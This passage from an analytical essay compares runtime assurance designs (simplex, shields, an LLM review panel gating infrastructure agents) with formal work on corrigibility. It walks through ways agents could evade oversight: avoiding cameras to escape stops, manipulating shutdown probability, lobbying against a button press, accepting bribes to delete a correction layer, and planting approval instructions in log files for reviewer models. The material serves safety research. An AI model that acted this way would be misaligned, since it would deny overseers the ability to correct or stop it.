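The trusted part still has to be correct. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) used model checking, which automatically verifies a design against its requirements, to help develop the decision logic for an industrial system. He then generated the hardware code from the result.

Mohan and colleagues used the same separation to protect against attackers. In their prototype, the main computer writes its proposed command to memory on the FPGA. The decision module on the FPGA chooses between that command and the fallback controller's, and only the FPGA sends commands on towards the motor. An intruder with full administrative control of the main computer can propose any command but can't force the system to execute it. If the intruder imitates the control program's normal timing, the timing check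 doesn't detect the intrusion, but the decision module still monitors the pendulum.

This protection requires that only authorised people have access to the trusted hardware and that nobody can reconfigure it while the system runs. Engineers must also be able to insert the decision module between the controller and the plant. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that some existing systems have no point where this can be done.

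#### One processor, two environments

The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a design that uses virtualization to run two separate control environments on one multi-core processor, so it doesn't need a second chip. One environment runs the drone's normal software, and the other runs only the minimum needed to control the aircraft. The research group built a drone that keeps flying safely after an attack kills its flight controller, and returns home if it detects a suspicious change to its flight plan.

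Running the learned controller and the fallback controller on one processor, separated by virtualization, saves weight and cost, but engineers then have to trust the processor and the virtualization software. If an attacker can break out of the normal environment, the fallback controller is no longer protected.

Even when the monitor runs on separate hardware, the learner can still interfere with it physically. A robot arm could knock over the camera that its decision module relies on without breaking any rule about collisions with people. To prevent this, the specification has to treat damage to the monitor as a harm too.

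### When the learning component is a software agent

The assumptions are harder to meet when the learner is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and change the settings of cloud services. The designers of the water tank's shield could list every water level, but nobody can list every state of a company's computer systems. Harm is also harder to define, because deleting a folder may be routine maintenance or may destroy the only copy of important data. The monitor is itself software, which the agent might be able to reach. AI developers and outside evaluators have reported models that interfered with shutdown or left their test environments, so designers can't assume the monitor is isolated from the agent.

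*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) adapts runtime assurance to agents that maintain cloud infrastructure. In one example, an agent has to free up disk space. It finds a folder of "active" backups, takes "active" to mean still in progress, and decides to delete them, but they are the database's only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete the files and the command is valid, so an ordinary access check would allow the deletion.

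#### A panel of models instead of a proof

In He and Yu's design, the agent can propose changes to the infrastructure but can't make them. Each proposal lists the intended changes and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and includes a signed record of the evidence the agent used. A panel of other language models reviews the proposal. The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They work in isolated environments and can't change the infrastructure either.

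Each reviewer returns a signed vote. A trusted program, the gate, carries out a proposed change only if the weighted votes reach a threshold, which rises with the possible harm. Reviewers in certain roles can veto a proposal. Each signature ties the vote to one proposal, one set of evidence and one version of the system's state, so nobody can reuse an old approval after the state has changed.

He and Yu separate two guarantees that the simplex proof combines. They prove that no change can take place without a valid approval, provided that every change has to pass through the gate and that nobody has compromised the gate, its keys or its list of reviewers. Like the simplex proof, this covers every proposal the agent could make. But they have no proof that an approved change is safe. For that they offer a statistical bound:

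$$\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \text{estimated residual risk}.$$

The estimate comes from how often the reviewers made mistakes, separately and together, on test cases.

#### How often the panel was wrong

He and Yu tested a prototype on synthetic maintenance scenarios, some based on public incidents. They labelled each scenario safe, unsafe or ambiguous and left the ambiguous ones out of the main results.

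| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% figure is about two approvals in 600 trials. The trials were 120 unsafe scenarios run five times each, so they provide less evidence than 600 different scenarios would. He and Yu also wrote the scenarios, the labelling rules and the software, and nobody knows how closely the scenarios resemble the changes agents propose in practice.

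The panel that used one model did no better than an agent reviewing its own work. This is another common-cause failure, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Different models can share mistakes too. He and Yu cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which found that programs written independently could still fail together. In He and Yu's simulation, based on their own test results, the diverse panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation between the reviewers' errors to 2.6% at a correlation of 0.75, and to 8.4% when the errors were fully correlated.

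The estimate also becomes less reliable as conditions change, for example if a provider updates one of the models or the agent starts proposing a different kind of change. Because the evidence is statistical, an agent that learned which unsafe proposals get through could send only those.

#### What the reviewers see, and what the gate protects

The trusted control software fetches the relevant system state and gives it directly to the reviewers, so they don't rely entirely on the agent's account. But they also read the agent's proposal and evidence, where an attacker can hide instructions to approve the change, for example in a log file. He and Yu use strict data formats and different models to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that these measures don't remove it.

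When the panel rejects a proposal, the infrastructure stays as it is, which is usually safe, but not during an outage that needs urgent repair. The panel also takes a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk, and may be unavailable. He and Yu therefore keep an emergency route under human control, with strong authentication and a record of every use. This route bypasses the panel, so an agent that gained access to it could act without approval.

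The proof about the gate can also depend on the panel's judgement. Some of the proposals in the tests changed access permissions, the kind of setting that stops an agent from bypassing the gate. If the panel wrongly approved a change that gave the agent direct access, the agent could make later changes without any approval. Designers could address this by adapting Mohan and colleagues' rule against reconfiguring the trusted chip while it runs, so that no proposal could change the gate's own permissions, keys or list of reviewers, even with the panel's approval.

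## Is a system with a switch or a shield corrigible?

A gate that no proposal can alter stops an agent from acting without approval. It doesn't stop the agent from misleading the people who give the approval, and it doesn't make the agent tell anyone if the gate breaks. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for all of this. They list four conditions that any corrigible agent has to meet:

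1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. It may create other agents only if those are corrigible too.

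In a machine with a switch or a shield, "the agent" could mean the learning component or the whole machine. The override doesn't change the learning component's disposition toward correction, so the claim that such a system is corrigible by construction makes sense only for the whole machine.

### Halting on request

A stop button is easy to add to a simplex architecture. The plant is in the recoverable region at every check, so the fallback controller can safely take over even if nothing is wrong. If the decision module also switches when it receives a halt request, the operator waits at most one check period for the switch.

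A shield can do the same if engineers add the request to its specification. "After a halt request, the fallback is in command within $k$ steps" is a safety property, like any requirement with a deadline. In temporal logic it reads

$$G\bigl(\text{halt} \rightarrow (\text{fallback} \vee X\,\text{fallback} \vee \dots \vee X^{k}\,\text{fallback})\bigr),$$

where $X^k$ means "$k$ steps later". A second rule can keep the fallback in command until an authorised person releases it. The safety automaton needs $k$ more states to count the steps since the request, and one more for "halted".

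In the game that produces the shield, the environment decides when the request to stop comes. The shield must therefore always keep the agent in a state from which it can stop in time, which restricts the agent even if no request ever comes. Suppose a car must stop within 3 seconds of a request. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it can lose 15 m/s in that time, so the shield never lets it drive faster than 15 m/s.

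The rule needs a fallback that is safe to stay in, which a pacemaker or an aeroplane low on fuel may not have.

Simplex also does well on alteration, which was its original purpose. The old controller can't block its own replacement if it can affect things only through its commands.

### A monitor or a person

A halt button is an addition to the usual design. In most of the systems described so far, a monitor of the physical state triggers the override under conditions that somebody specified in advance. People have other reasons to intervene. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons for changing an agent's goal: the developers specified it wrongly, the agent generalised wrongly from its training, or the developers' preferences changed after deployment.

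A monitor can catch the first two kinds of error if they lead towards a state that the specification forbids, but it can't catch the third. If a town decides that it no longer wants delivery robots in the park, the decision doesn't change the position, speed or battery charge of a robot there, so the monitor can't detect it. Someone has to send a request, and the system needs an input for it.

The monitor can also override a person's instruction. When a passenger tells a car to overtake and the learning component proposes it, the decision module checks the proposal like any other and may block it. In a simplex architecture, a request to halt never causes this conflict, because switching to the fallback is always safe, but a request to continue can. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the person or the monitor prevails, as they did when they let F-16 pilots cancel a recovery. Under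 Soares and colleagues' first condition, the programmers' decision prevails in general, whereas a shield that nobody can switch off enforces its specification even when the programmers object.

### Influence on whether the person asks

A system can obey every stop request and still act so that it receives few of them. For example, the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for completing a trip on the direct route, but an operator watches that route on camera and stops half the trips, so the average reward is 5. A hidden route behind the buildings has no cameras, and nobody ever stops the robot there. Taking it reduces the reward by 1, to 9. A learner that counts the reward lost to overrides takes the hidden route, and a shield with a perfect halt rule allows this because the robot would still stop within $k$ steps of any request.

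Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent gets $v$ if nobody stops it and $c$ if somebody does, and it goes unstopped with probability $p$. By some manipulation that costs it $\chi$ when it goes unstopped, it can raise that probability by $\delta$. The manipulation changes its expected reward by

$$\delta\,(v-\chi-c) - p\,\chi.$$

For the robot, this is $0.5\times 9 - 0.5\times 1 = 4$. The manipulation is worthwhile if $c$ is low enough, whatever the other numbers are.

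A shield can't prevent this by enforcing halt requests more strictly. Its proof assumes that the environment may or may not send the halt signal at any step, so it holds for every sequence of signals, including one with no halt signal at all. The shield can't distinguish an operator who has no complaint from one whom the robot has misled. The two differ in what they would have done with better information, but a safety property is checked against one run at a time, and a record of that run doesn't show what the operator would have done otherwise.

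Engineers can still forbid particular methods. "The robot never leaves camera coverage" and "the robot sends its unedited video to the control room at all times" are both ordinary safety properties, and the first removes the hidden route from the permitted actions. But each such rule blocks only one way of influencing the operator's judgement, just as a specification's list of harms covers only the harms it names. A robot that sends all its video can still choose what to do in front of the camera. The problem grows with the number of ways the component can reach people, from a valve controller, which has almost none, to a language model that writes the reports on its own work and can influence its overseers with every sentence.

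### Broken safety measures

Neither a switch nor a shield gives the learning component any tendency to report faults. In the earlier example of a distance sensor that reads 10 metres too high, the learning component might have a camera that shows the wall is closer, but nothing in the architecture would lead it to report this. If overrides have been reducing its reward, it stands to get more reward when the monitor stops working.

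Separate circuits can do some of the reporting. A timer can switch control to the fallback if the decision module hasn't sent a signal for, say, 0.2 seconds. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a stop button that works on the same principle. A control centre keeps sending the agent permission to continue, signed with a key that the agent doesn't have. The agent's software treats a missing signal as a press of the button, so a broken link stops the agent instead of leaving it running without a working button. To defeat this, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and its owners can make both very difficult.

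This design covers only the faults that someone anticipated. Soares and colleagues also want an agent to notice and report unexpected failures of its safety measures. In a simplex architecture, only the learning component could do that, and the architecture is designed so that nobody has to rely on that component.

### Successors

The outside layer has a clear advantage when a system modifies itself. In the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues, the simplex proof still holds after retraining, and for the same reason it would still hold if the network rewrote itself.

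New systems that the learning component creates or brings in are harder to control, because their actions don't pass through its decision module. The component might start another program, hire a contractor or take control of a second robot. Where the decision module can detect the creation of an agent, a rule can require each new agent to have its own decision module. The engineers then need a complete list of the ways the component can create an agent.

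Holtman writes that corrigibility is often easy to achieve for a self-driving car, by giving it an emergency off switch and making sure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people from using it. It becomes hard, he says, when an agent has an unlimited capacity to create or take over new actuators, as any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection does. Soares and colleagues also find it straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. In their account, problems arise when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building agents that have no button.

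### Corrigibility as a matter of architecture

Some writers propose placing corrigibility in the system around the learner, even for advanced AI. In *Addressing corrigibility in near-future AI systems* (AI and Ethics, 2024), Erez Firt proposes a corrigible software architecture with a controller layer. This would replace the search for a corrigible utility function, a way of scoring outcomes that would make an agent accept correction. In his design, the reinforcement learner is a solver inside the architecture, and agency belongs to the system as a whole. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) make a similar claim in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, a preprint from the company ARYA Labs about its own product. They say an authorisation program outside the agent's reach supplies corrigibility "as a property of deployment".

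There is a good argument for this view. Engineers can inspect an architecture and prove things about it, which they can't do for the motives of a large neural network. A guarantee that needs no knowledge of those motives still holds if training has gone wrong without anyone noticing.

But treating the whole system as the agent doesn't change what the system does to people. If a solver inside the architecture learns to write reports that keep the operator from pressing the button, and the controller passes those reports on, the whole system is manipulating the operator. It fails the second condition whether we call the solver or the whole system the agent. Firt's approach works for halting, where the controller can enforce the halt, and for self-modification, where the controller stays the same while the solver changes.

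### The motive that remains

Soares and colleagues reject restraint. They compare it to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They think it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and that the aim should be an agent that never has an incentive to resist.

Suppose the programmers add a penalty for deception. An agent that still gains by changing the programmers' beliefs then has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't count as deception. The search may fail, but Soares and colleagues think that running it is already a mistake, because someone has programmed a computer to carry out a search that will harm them if it succeeds.

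Their objection doesn't contradict the simplex proof, which assumes that commands are the component's only means of influence. An agent with a motive to resist is, in effect, looking for other means. A water tank controller has none to find because its only output is the setting of one valve, so it makes no practical difference whether training left it with something like a motive. An agent that edits files and writes to its supervisors has many more possible means of influence, and the engineers have to account for all of them for the proof to apply.

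The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues doesn't look like an uncredited reinvention of simplex, though simplex is older than the word "corrigibility" in this sense. The paper argues against relying on restraint and looks for something that simplex never offered. None of its eight references is about simplex, runtime assurance or control engineering. Five concern the motives and dangers of advanced AI, two are classics of decision theory, and one describes a circuit design that a genetic algorithm produced. The simplex report of 1995 and Sha's article of 2001 came out too early to cite the paper. The reference lists therefore show only that the paper didn't draw openly on the engineering work.

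### Taking the motive away

Rewarding the robot for being stopped can remove its reason to hide from the operator. If a stopped trip earns 10, the same as a completed one, the robot no longer prefers the hidden route, which earns 9. If a stopped trip earned 12, the robot would try to get itself stopped. Soares and colleagues note that such an agent might do deliberate harm so that someone presses the button. The reward for being stopped has to match what the agent would otherwise have earned, so the agent has to recalculate it as circumstances change.

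This idea, called utility indifference, comes from Stuart Armstrong. In the version in "Corrigibility", the agent shuts down when told to and won't give up any utility to change the probability of being told. The paper also shows two ways this can fail.

- **The agent doesn't look after its own shutdown mechanism.** Before anyone presses the button, it acts as if nobody ever will. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a halt command.
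- **It "manages the news".** Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin shows heads. The agent values being stopped at whatever it expects to get when it isn't stopped, so it now values both cases at 10, and it builds the arm.

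#### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman set out to repair this design. His example is an agent that runs a car factory. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars, worth 2 each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps the public will press a button, and from then on a petrol car is worth −2. The agent can instead build 9 petrol cars in a step and use the remaining capacity to lobby, which delays the button press by 0.6 of a step. Five rounds of lobbying reduce the value of its production by 10 but gain three more steps of petrol cars, worth 30 more than electric cars before discounting. In the simulations the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. When one round could delay the press by one and a half steps or more, the public never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime of 25 steps.

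The safety layer is a correction that the agent receives at the moment of the press:

$$f = V_N - V_S.$$

$V_N$ is the reward the agent could still have earned under the old goal, and $V_S$ is what it can earn under the new one. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, $V_N$ is $20n$ and $V_S$ is $10n$. The agent receives a correction of $10n$ and then earns $10n$ from electric cars, so the press does not change its total reward. With the correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars at all five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compares.

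This agent has full knowledge of its world, including when the press will come and which actions would disable the layer. It doesn't take those actions because it gains nothing by them. The guarantee therefore differs from that of a simplex architecture, where the component may have much to gain from an unsafe action but cannot get it past the decision module.

Holtman also makes the reward function a physical part of the machine, so accidents, attackers or the agent itself could change it. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the utility function sits outside the world and nothing can alter it, which Holtman partly blames for their agent's neglect of its shutdown behaviour. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has a reason to protect that function, including the layer.

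#### What the proof requires

Holtman proves that the corrected agent acts like an agent with the old goal before the button press and like one with the new goal afterwards. The proof requires three conditions. Whenever the agent chooses an action, at least one of the best available actions must leave its reward function intact. The reward functions must give the same values whichever agent uses them. The physics of the world must not depend on which reward function is stored in the agent's computer. Holtman also assumes that the agent's sensors report correctly.

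The first condition fails in what Holtman calls hostile universes. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor starts to lobby. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, which raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. With a penalty that large, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites, and anyone who threatens to change its reward function can extort a car or two, even if the threat is barely credible.

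The layer also leaves the agent indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If disabling the button doesn't change the number of cars the agent gets, it may or may not do so. If disabling it brings in even slightly more cars, the agent does it. Holtman therefore wants the button built so that tampering always means fewer cars, as with the signed permission messages. This makes his proof about motives rely on physical security too.

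It also leaves the agent indifferent to what happens after the button is pressed. In another simulation, the corrected agent let its electric-car line fail because saving it would have meant making one fewer petrol car. Holtman fixed this with a further penalty that applies whenever an agent with the new goal could no longer achieve a minimum amount. The same penalty made the agent choose a stoppable design for a second petrol-car line, where before it had been indifferent. But the penalty doesn't cover, for example, a subordinate system that builds only engines, because the new goal counts finished cars. Holtman claims that his agent meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button, but his proof for the requirement about successors assumes that an advanced agent will generally want to keep control of its subordinates for its own reasons.

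### An argument about the layer

When Holtman announced the work in a forum thread titled *New paper*, a researcher objected, among other things, that if corrigibility is a separate layer, the model could work out how to disable it. Holtman answered that his agent may know how to disable the layer, but that this doesn't matter because the layer gives the agent an incentive to preserve it.

His answer is sound for the agent in the proof, but the designer of a simplex architecture can't use it, because the layer is outside the component and doesn't change the component's goals. The designer has to answer the same objection by isolating the layer from the component.

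The critic also argued that an agent indifferent to one button still has many other ways of influencing people to give it a higher reward. Holtman agreed, giving the example of an agent that wants more petrol cars and might start a hobby club where people enjoy building engines. He sees the button as a way to correct bad influence once someone has identified it, without the agent fighting back. This is a reasonable aim for a safety layer, but the button doesn't rule out manipulation, and it doesn't help if the influence keeps people from noticing that anything is wrong.

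The critic considered the objection about training the hardest to meet. Holtman's agent has an explicit reward function and maximises it perfectly, whereas nobody can be sure that a trained neural network pursues the reward it was trained on. Holtman conceded that some of the layer's effect could be lost if designers only put it into the training objective. He would prefer to add it to the finished agent, but said it was unclear whether and how that could work for a neural network. Most learning components in this field are neural networks. For them, the guarantee about commands is available now, but designers can at best hope that training will produce the one about motives.

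### Following instructions without shaping them

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. It defines a formal variant, shutdown instructability, and proves that this implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, the preservation of human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to the user. A shield's halt rule satisfies the instruction-following part of the definition. The proof requires more than following instructions, because an overseer who never learns of a danger won't give an instruction about it.

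*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses the incentive to influence the overseer. It replaces the agent's goal with a prediction of how much reward an action would bring if the agent could prevent all updates to its goal without losing any reward. The agent then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without considering how its choice will affect later ones. For the delivery robot, the direct route scores 10, because the prediction leaves out the operator's stops, and the route without cameras scores 9, so the robot stays where the operator can see it. Q-learning makes the same choice when its records contain the executed actions, as the theory of safe interruptibility predicts.

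According to the paper, goals of this kind give the agent an incentive to allow overrides in the middle of an action and a reason not to deliberately modify itself. The evidence comes from small grid worlds and from language models that received the goal in their prompts. Prompting can show that a model understands such a goal and acts on it in a test. It remains unclear whether a model trained on the goal would really adopt it, which is the same problem that Holtman's critic raised.

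### When someone has modified the agent

Nayebi (2026) also builds corrigibility into the agent's goals, but divides them into five separate utility functions, which cover deference to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on any of the other four. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers correctly in a formal off-switch game. Because the functions include truthfulness, they come closer to Soares and colleagues' conditions than any shield does, but someone still has to train a network to recognise lies.

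Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, the attacker could turn the agent into one that behaves perfectly while it runs the program and disables its off switch if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether any given program will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

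The proof is less of an obstacle to runtime assurance than it sounds, because a decision module checks one command at a time, which is a finite calculation, and never has to predict what the component will eventually do. Even if the agent in the proof ran its program for years before issuing the command to disable the off switch, the decision module would block that command, provided that the engineers had included the off switch in the model and the command had to pass through the decision module.

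Nayebi similarly recovers a positive result by limiting the question to a finite number of steps. Within that limit, which the paper calls a "decidable island", an algorithm can certify that a modified agent is safe. A shield with a horizon of 20 steps has the same kind of restriction. The check at run time must still recognise a violation. It can detect that a switch has been disabled, but it may not be able to distinguish a report that leaves the operator slightly too confident from an honest one.
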